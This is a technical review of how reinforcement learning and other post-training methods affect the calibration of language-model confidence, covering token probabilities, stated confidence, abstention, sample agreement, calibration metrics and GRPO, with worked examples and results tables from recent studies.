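# Calibration of language models under reinforcement learning: token probabilities, stated confidence, abstention and agreement among samples

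## Background: calibration, its metrics and reinforcement learning

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950, and statisticians have worked on the problem since. Calibration matters for large language models, which generate text one small piece, or token, at a time, because people ask them all kinds of questions and often have little besides apparent confidence to tell a sound answer from a wrong one. Unlike a weather forecast, a language model's answer usually doesn't come with a probability, so researchers look for its confidence in four main places: token probabilities, stated confidence, abstention and agreement among samples.

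Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the most known moons?" and answers "Saturn" (the figures in this example are invented). The model assigned a probability of 0.97 to the word "Saturn" as it wrote it, which is its token-probability confidence. When asked how sure it is, it writes "80%", which is its stated confidence, or what most papers call verbalized confidence. When told that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, it still answers "Saturn"; declining to answer would have been abstention. Over ten fresh runs of the same question, it answers "Saturn" seven times and "Jupiter" three times, so its sample agreement, also known as self-consistency, is seven out of ten.

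These numbers differ in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that token probabilities, stated confidence and behavior such as refusing to answer are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Sample agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence). Stated confidence did best on a different test, which measures how few errors remain as the least confident answers are discarded. With only 50 questions, all of these differences lie within wide error bars, so the result doesn't show which measure is better.

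Abstention is also distinct from the other measures of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Write $p$ for the confidence in an answer and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration is then

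$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), if a model is calibrated, we expect 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. If a model answers "Saturn" with confidence 0.97, the answer is either right or wrong, and we can't tell from that answer alone whether 0.97 was the proper figure.

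A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, for a specified measure of confidence and a specified set of questions. Suppose a model gets 75% of a quiz right, with an average token probability of 0.95 and an average stated confidence of 0.65. On the same answers, it is overconfident by token probability and underconfident by stated confidence. A model can also be good at its task and still be overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one from 2016. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The new network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

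Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, since its confidence never varies. A model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly overconfident. Terminology varies between papers, and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses "absolute calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy and "failure prediction" for discrimination.

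Behavioral calibration applies the same idea to confidence inferred from a model's behavior. It is high if a model abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong, or if its samples agree mostly when they are right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a modest example. In its main comparison, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every dataset.

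### Four metrics

Every metric below is computed from a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for each of $N$ answers. These metrics all have weaknesses that can change the conclusion about a model.

Expected calibration error (ECE) begins by sorting the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ one takes the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$:

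$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped into bins by confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Binning is necessary because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite test rarely contains enough answers at exactly 0.83, for example, to measure accuracy there.

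Positive calibration error (PCE) keeps only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m) > \mathrm{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This metric is the overconfident part of ECE. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside ECE to isolate overconfidence during reinforcement learning.

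The Brier score uses no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares answers with each other. Let $p^{+}$ be the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and $p^{-}$ that of a randomly drawn wrong one:

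$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a tie as half a win. This matters for coarse confidence measures such as agreement among ten samples, where ties are common because the measure moves only in steps of a tenth.

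A toy example shows how the four metrics behave. A model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.3. It gets three of the first five right and two of the second five. It is overconfident by 0.3 in the upper bin and underconfident by 0.1 in the lower bin, so ECE is 0.20 and PCE is 0.15. Changing the confidences to 0.6 and 0.4, the accuracy in each bin, reduces both errors to zero without changing any answers.

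| Metric | Confidences 0.9 and 0.3 | Confidences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| PCE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Calibration goes from poor to perfect, but AUROC does not change because the answers are still ranked in the same order. The Brier score improves only in part because it reflects both calibration and ranking. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 are calibrated, but they still do little to identify which answers are wrong. In the original column, average confidence was 0.60 and accuracy was 0.50. The difference of 0.10 equals the PCE of 0.15 minus the 0.05 that the underconfident bin contributed to ECE. A model can therefore have a PCE above zero without being overconfident on average over the whole set.

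Few developers publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is OpenAI's older report on GPT-4.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

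A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the network computes a score $z_k$ (a logit) for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Whoever runs the model can set the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the network's own. If these are 0.8 for "Saturn" and 0.2 for "Jupiter", they become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so it can also be used to correct a model's confidence without changing its top answer. Guo and colleagues found that fitting this single number after training, on held-out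 data, was often the most effective way to calibrate a classifier.

To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that ends the reply. This is called sampling, and it is why ten runs of one question can give different answers. Agreement among the samples therefore depends on temperature. Near $T = 0$ the ten replies are nearly identical, so agreement is close to 100% on any question.

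The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Ma and colleagues use the product unchanged. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which would be 0.9 in that example, so that long answers are not penalized. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer from five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score rose from 0.149 with a bare question to 0.732 with the prompt that had produced the answer.

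Token probability and sample agreement roughly coincide at $T = 1$ for a model that replies at once with a single token, so a probability of 0.97 for "Saturn" means about 97 "Saturn" replies in 100. They can differ for the many current models that first write a reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer. By the time such a model reaches the answer, the trace has usually settled on "Saturn", and the probability of writing it again is near 1. Another run may produce a trace that settles on "Jupiter", which then gets a probability near 1. Token probability therefore depends on a single trace, while sample agreement measures how much the answers vary across traces. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that answer-token probabilities were a poor guide to correctness levels in their question-answering experiments, and attributed this to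 the model settling on an answer during the trace.

The trace complicates stated confidence in a similar way. Finlay and colleagues point out that a percentage the model writes before its reasoning can only estimate the chance that it will solve the question. If the model writes the percentage after its answer, it can take the trace into account and estimate the chance that this answer is right. The two percentages can therefore differ even when both are well calibrated.

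### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the network to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the responses of a base model and a model with further training to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

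Pretraining minimizes log loss, which in expectation is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the next token. It therefore pushes token probabilities towards calibration, but this calibration is to how often tokens occur in text rather than how often answers are correct.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it consists mostly of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example outputs, such as good answers to user requests. Lambert describes SFT as a per-token update, the same kind of learning as pretraining but on more selective material.

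Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards whole responses. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human judgments about which of two or more responses is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. People are often not directly involved in the scoring. In the recipe of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented model, an existing open reward model generates every score, with a deduction for excessive length. Such a reward depends on whether an answer is true only so far as the people who supplied the judgments noticed.

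Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs generated code against tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. Damani and colleagues write the usual reward as 1 if the output matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

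The order of these stages varies, and some developers skip stages. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists SFT followed by one of the two kinds of reinforcement learning as a common pattern. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who want reasoning or agent skills often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-following model to RLVR. *Rufus-Air* puts RLHF last. Damani and colleagues use neither SFT nor RLHF in their main experiments and start RLVR from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. When a study compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, the "before" model may therefore have gone through some of these stages or none.

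### One GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it to train its DeepSeekMath model. According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the aim was to train with fewer resources than an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), requires. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question.

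An update goes as follows. The model generates a group of responses to one prompt, say eight. The checker gives each a reward, and suppose two are right and six wrong, so that the rewards are two 1s and six 0s with an average of 0.25. Each response $i$ then gets an advantage, its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average $m$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

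Here $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the two right responses and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. Then it moves to other prompts and repeats. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

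Usually, a clipping rule also removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in a single update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Damani and colleagues drop the penalty, and Finlay and colleagues drop both the penalty and the division by $\sigma$.

Training with a plain correctness reward directly changes token probabilities. The expected reward for a prompt equals the probability that a sampled response is right, so training moves probability towards right responses. It also tends to sharpen the probabilities even where the model is wrong, because of how the objective behaves at its optimum. Agreement among samples changes too, since the samples are drawn from the same distribution. However, the reward doesn't compare probability with accuracy, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model would give it 99 times in 100 or 3 times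 in 100.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), most prompts don't ask the model to state its confidence, and when one does, a given answer gets the same reward whether the model says "60%" or "99%". Training can still change the stated percentage, because it updates the weights that produce it, but the reward doesn't push the percentage towards accuracy.

The binary reward also discourages abstention. Damani and colleagues note that it gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. In the group of eight above, an "I don't know" among the six failures would have received the same −0.58 as the wrong answers, and the update would have made it less probable.

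## Confidence read from answer-token probabilities

Token probabilities take the least extra computation of any measure of a language model's confidence, because the model already calculates them when it generates text. Researchers turn them into a single score in at least five ways, and the scores for the same answer can differ widely. Reinforcement learning also affects these scores differently, so a claim that training made a model's token probabilities overconfident depends on which score the researchers used.

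### Five measures built from token probabilities

In a multiple-choice test the whole answer can be one letter, and the simplest measure of the model's confidence is the probability it gives that letter when writing it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, call this letter the decision token. They rewrite questions with longer answers as lettered choices so that the decision is always a single token.

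For an answer of several tokens, one can use the product of the token probabilities or, to avoid penalizing long answers, their geometric mean. *C$^2$GSPG* (2025), which proposes a training method, uses the mean, which for a string of $n$ tokens is

$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before token $t$. The product of the token probabilities is the chance of generating exactly that string, but the length-normalized probability is not the chance of any event. If a thousand tokens have probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.9, the chance of generating the same sequence again is about 1 in $10^{46}$. Kim and Kang average over the answer alone, while *C$^2$GSPG* averages over the whole generated sequence, so its score for a response with a long reasoning trace mostly reflects how predictable the reasoning was.

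When the prompt limits the answer to a few options, one can also divide by the total probability of those options. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, call the result normalized confidence:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} c(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of options. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters 0.20 together, with the remaining 0.50 on words such as "The" that could also open a reply. The raw confidence in "B" is 0.30 and the normalized confidence is 0.60. Xie and colleagues compared the two on five open models and seven tasks. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, normalizing raised the average AUROC from 0.538, little better than chance, to 0.748. For GLM-4-9B it made almost no difference (0.791 against 0.792). Raw probabilities can thus make a model's confidence look uninformative merely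 because the model spreads probability over different ways to begin.

For free-form answers, which have no list of options, Xie and colleagues let the model answer, then ask "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Unlike the other four measures, which describe how likely the model was to write certain words, this one describes how the model classifies an existing answer. A model may split its probability between "Sinclair Lewis" and "It was Sinclair Lewis", which lowers the probability of each string, and still give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for both.

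### One reasoning trace or all of them

As the Saturn and Jupiter example showed, a model that reasons first can be nearly certain after each trace and still give different answers from run to run. To make this exact, write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a reasoning trace and $a$ for an answer. The software reads off $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given the trace that the model happened to write. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the question at all is the marginal probability, an average over every trace it might have written:

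$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose six out of ten traces end in "A" and four end in "B", and the model always assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter its trace reached. The marginal probability of "A" is then $0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01$, or about 0.60. If "A" is right, 60% of the runs are right, but every run has a confidence of 0.99.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) calls the two quantities query uncertainty, before the model has settled on a trace, and reasoning uncertainty, once it has. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) connects them by defining a distribution over answers at every point in the trace, averaged over all the ways the reasoning could continue. In the example, the probability of "A" starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the trace. A long response has too many possible traces to add up, so researchers estimate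 the marginal probability by sampling. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can have a high marginal probability because many traces lead to it, even if no single trace is probable.

A probability near 1 is right when the trace contains a correct and complete calculation, but it is a mistake for the model to give 0.99 to the conclusions of good and bad traces alike. This also happens in vision-language models, which take images as input. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that their answers become nearly certain when they follow a trace.

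### Before and after post-training

Researchers have suspected for some years that post-training harms the calibration of token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced the forerunner of the "Yes" measure. In it, the model classifies its own answer as true or false, and the probability of "True" is the confidence. The paper found that models could judge their own answers fairly well, especially with worked examples in the prompt, but that models trained with RLHF tended to be overconfident. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found a higher ECE after post-training than before.

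In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended OpenAI's comparison to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers. They used four multiple-choice question sets, ranging from factual recall to GPQA's expert questions, and read confidence from the probability of the answer letter. In most model families, ECE was higher after instruction tuning. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, so their confidence hardly varied. Mistral's models were the notable exception.

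Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral again gave one letter a probability close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probability spread over several letters and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suggest that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but stress that they couldn't see those methods. Instruction tuning also usually combines supervised fine-tuning with some kind of reinforcement learning, so comparing a base model with its finished version can't show which method changed the probabilities. To find out, researchers have to apply each method separately.

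### Supervised fine-tuning against GRPO

Yaldiz and colleagues ran such an experiment on Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once with SFT and once with GRPO. They did this separately on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and on 500 examples from OpenAI Moderation (prompts to label "Safe" or "Unsafe"). They tested the models on the rest of those sets and on two related sets not used in training, OpenBookQA and XSTest. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, using the decision token's probability as confidence.

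| Test set | Qwen3 size | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| | 4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| | 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (no training) | 1.7B | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 |
| | 4B | 88.4 / 10.7 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 6.7 |
| | 8B | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
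| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| | 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| | 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest (no training) | 1.7B | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |
| | 4B | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| | 8B | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than SFT in eleven of the twelve rows, but SFT gave lower ECE in all twelve. In the confidence histograms, the starting models and the GRPO models gave most of their answers a probability near 1, while the SFT models spread their confidence more widely. GRPO still lowered ECE from its starting value in every row, which Yaldiz and colleagues attribute to the gain in accuracy.

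The SFT models reply immediately with the decision token, while the GRPO models write a reasoning trace first. For a model without a trace, $P(a \mid x, r)$ and $P(a \mid x)$ are the same number, and SFT trains that number directly with log loss on the correct letter. The GRPO figure is the probability after a trace. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the trace, because Yaldiz and colleagues report neither GRPO without a trace nor SFT with one. They also selected the best-performing checkpoint on the test set, which probably inflates the results of all the fine-tuned models slightly.

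To find out why GRPO left confidence so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per training question from the starting models at temperature 1. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and the question set, had a decision token with a probability above 0.99. Right and wrong answers alike had probabilities this high. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of responses that the model already produces, so Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that plain RLVR can't improve calibration here, because there are almost no responses with moderate confidence to reinforce. They are right, but the reward is also an obstacle. It is 1 for any right answer, so it would not have favored moderate responses even if there had been plenty.

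Yaldiz and colleagues then tested where the near certainty comes from. They took questions that a model had answered with a probability close to 1 and replaced each reasoning trace with one from a different question that had reached a different label. The model switched to the label of the inserted trace in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. They call the decision token an "extraction step" that copies the trace's conclusion without assessing it. The swap is good evidence for this, since a model that checked the conclusion against the question should often have kept its original answer or at least lost some confidence. The traces may still contain signs of doubt, a possibility they leave to future work.

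These results seem to conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who found that Qwen3's letter probabilities stayed spread out. Trace length may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. Müller and colleagues describe Qwen3 as weighing several options in long traces, while Yaldiz and colleagues capped their GRPO generations at 256 tokens. If the model has not settled on an answer by the end of a long trace, more of the choice remains to be made at the last token.

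High confidence is also partly a matter of scale, which can be corrected after training. Yaldiz and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, to map confidence to accuracy on some of the OpenAI Moderation examples. On the rest of that set, the ECE of the GRPO models dropped from 10.7–12.2% to 4.1–4.9%. But such a correction can lower ECE just by moving a nearly constant confidence of 0.99 down to the model's accuracy of 0.88, which does little to show which answers are wrong.

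All three models started out overconfident, so the experiment can't show what GRPO does to a well-calibrated model. Yaldiz and colleagues expect such a model to become overconfident too. They argue that if the correct label had a probability of 0.7 after the trace, each reward would push that probability up. They leave testing this to future work, and their argument omits wrong answers, which push the probability back down. A small calculation can show whether the two pushes balance at the right confidence.

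### Why a correctness reward sharpens probabilities

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, perhaps because they differ only in a fact it never learned. Answer "A" is right for 60% of them and "B" for the other 40%. The model gives "A" the same probability $q$ on all of them, so training can change only $q$.

Log loss, the objective of pretraining and SFT, is on average

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

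If "A" is right on 60% of a set of two-choice questions and "B" on the rest, a model that gives "A" probability $q$ on each question has an expected log loss of $-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1 - q)$. This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. At $q = 0.99$ it is 1.85, because the loss is very large in the 40% of cases in which "B" is right. A model that minimizes log loss therefore ends up calibrated on these questions.

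With a correctness reward, the model earns on average

$$J(q) = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

The average reward rises linearly with $q$ and is highest at $q = 1$. The calibrated model earns 0.52 on average, and the model that always says "A" earns 0.60. Wrong answers push $q$ down, but right answers push it up harder at every value of $q$. The slope of the reward with respect to $z$, the score the network produces for "A" relative to "B", is $0.2\,q(1-q)$. This slope shrinks as $q$ approaches 1 but never reaches zero or changes sign. The corresponding slope for log loss is $0.6 - q$, which is zero at 0.6 and pulls $q$ back when it rises above that.

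The pull towards 1 exists whenever one answer is right even slightly more often than the others, but it is weak when the margin is small. If "A" and "B" were right equally often, the reward would be 0.5 for every $q$, so there would be no pull. A penalty for drifting from a reference model would stop $q$ short of 1. In the idealized case of a one-token answer, a penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of "A" in the reference model by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference probability of 0.6, the best $q$ is about 0.69. But Xie and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, and Yaldiz and colleagues dropped the penalty, so in these experiments it could do little or nothing to limit $q$.

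When a model writes a trace before answering, the reward applies to the whole response. The reward goes up when more of the traces lead to "A", so it drives the marginal probability $P(a \mid x)$ towards 1. The probability of the decision token after the trace was already above 0.99 in nearly all of the responses that Yaldiz and colleagues sampled, so it had almost no room to rise. A study that measures only this probability can therefore miss most of the sharpening.

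### The same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO

Xie and colleagues give the argument a good test, partly by accident. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from the training sets of seven benchmarks. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. For the four benchmarks with fixed options, they read confidence from the normalized probability of the label. For the other three (the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the trivia questions of TriviaQA, with and without supporting documents), they used the normalized probability of "Yes".

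| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

These are averages over the seven benchmarks. SFT improved every measure. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and GRPO left AUROC practically unchanged. The only deterioration from the starting model is DPO's lower AUROC, although the abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and a confidence that stays near 1.

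The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, since GRPO was the last stage of Qwen3's own training, according to Xie and colleagues. Their experiment shows what further GRPO does and that SFT afterwards can repair calibration, but it can't show how well calibrated the model was before any reinforcement learning. The "base" models in the study by Yaldiz and colleagues are also Qwen3 models, so the same caution applies there.

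SFT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same task used to measure confidence. The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" with the right reply, for a mixture of right and wrong answers, so SFT applied log loss directly to the "Yes" probability that Xie and colleagues later used as confidence. For the fixed options, it did the same with the probability of the label. Ordinary SFT on long example responses may do much less for calibration.

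GRPO used the same Yes/No questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct judgment, so TriviaQA directly tests the argument about sharpening. If 44% of the answers in a group are right and the model can't tell them apart, log loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.44, but expected reward is highest when it always replies "No". If more than half are right, expected reward is highest when it always replies "Yes". GRPO should therefore make confidence jump from 0 to 1 where accuracy passes 50%.

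Xie and colleagues found this on TriviaQA without documents. They sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows the four middle groups, each with its accuracy and then its average confidence. Because each model's answers were sorted separately, a row doesn't cover the same questions for every model.

| Group, from lowest confidence | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
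|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 34% / 0.98 | 23% / 0.31 | 30% / 0.00 |
| 5th | 45% / 1.00 | 44% / 0.46 | 44% / 0.01 |
| 6th | 59% / 1.00 | 64% / 0.64 | 67% / 0.96 |
| 7th | 74% / 1.00 | 81% / 0.78 | 79% / 1.00 |

After SFT, confidence follows accuracy closely. After GRPO, it jumps from 0.01 to 0.96 between a group with 44% accuracy and one with 67%. The starting model's confidence also jumps, but too early, between its third and fourth groups, where accuracy is still below 35%. Xie and colleagues noticed that GRPO and DPO moved the jump to near 50% accuracy and called this interesting, but didn't connect it to the form of the reward.

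The result also shows that sharpening can occur without overconfidence on average. Across all ten groups, the starting model was clearly overconfident on these questions, with an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.54. After GRPO, its average confidence was 0.50, slightly below its accuracy of 0.54. ECE was still 0.191 because the model was badly underconfident in the lower groups and overconfident in the upper ones. Multiple-choice labels differ because the best letter earns the most reward even if it is right less than half the time, so the reward pushes every confidence up. On CommonsenseQA after GRPO, even the least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 0.90, and fewer than half of them were right.

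Xie and colleagues also tested GLM-4-9B as released, and its ECE was between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four benchmarks with fixed options, close to that of Qwen3-4B after SFT. This complicates their general explanation, which is that nearly all modern language models go through reinforcement learning last and that it fundamentally produces this kind of sharpening. Either GLM-4-9B had little reinforcement learning of this kind, or something in its training prevented or undid the effect. Xie and colleagues don't say which.

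### Does the reward force a model onto a single response?

Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that if the objective has no term that rewards varied output, any optimal solution gives probability 1 to a single correct response, or trajectory (Proposition 4.1). They present the overconfidence of RLVR models as a structural consequence of the objective.

The proof treats the expected reward as a linear function of the response probabilities. A linear function over the set of all probability distributions reaches its maximum at one or more corners of that set, where a corner is a distribution that puts all the probability on one response. This shows that at least one optimum is a single response, but not that every optimum is. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses and one wrong one. Giving the correct ones a probability of 0.5 each earns an expected reward of 1, and so does giving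 one of them all the probability. The longer proof in the paper's appendix also finds that any distribution confined to correct responses reaches the same maximum, but it then considers only optima at a corner, which assumes the conclusion.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the objective depends only on the total probability of the correct responses, not on how the model divides it among them. That division doesn't affect confidence in an answer either. If every response with nonzero probability ends in the right answer, $P(a \mid x)$ is 1 however many such responses there are, and a confidence of 1 is perfectly calibrated. The 60/40 example is different because the model can't tell the questions apart. The objective is then maximized only by always giving one answer, which is wrong 40% of the time, though the model can still write that answer in any number of ways.

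Training may nevertheless concentrate a model on few responses, for reasons that have to do with the path it takes. Imagine that the model has a separate score for each complete response. If response $i$ has probability $p_i$ and all correct responses together have probability $J$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the score of a correct response is

$$p_i\,(1 - J)$$

If the only two correct responses have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03, they get pushes of 0.20 and 0.02. The more common response gets ten times the push, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. Both pushes shrink as $J$ approaches 1, so probability concentrates more slowly as the model gets better at the question.

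Sampling adds to this, because training can't reinforce a response that isn't sampled. In a group of eight responses, one with probability 0.30 appears at least once 94% of the time, and one with probability 0.03 only 22% of the time. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves versions of both effects under its own assumptions and calls them reinforcement bias and selection bias. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise points to the finite number of responses sampled per problem during training. Proposition 4.1 needs a premise of this kind about training dynamics to reach its conclusion.

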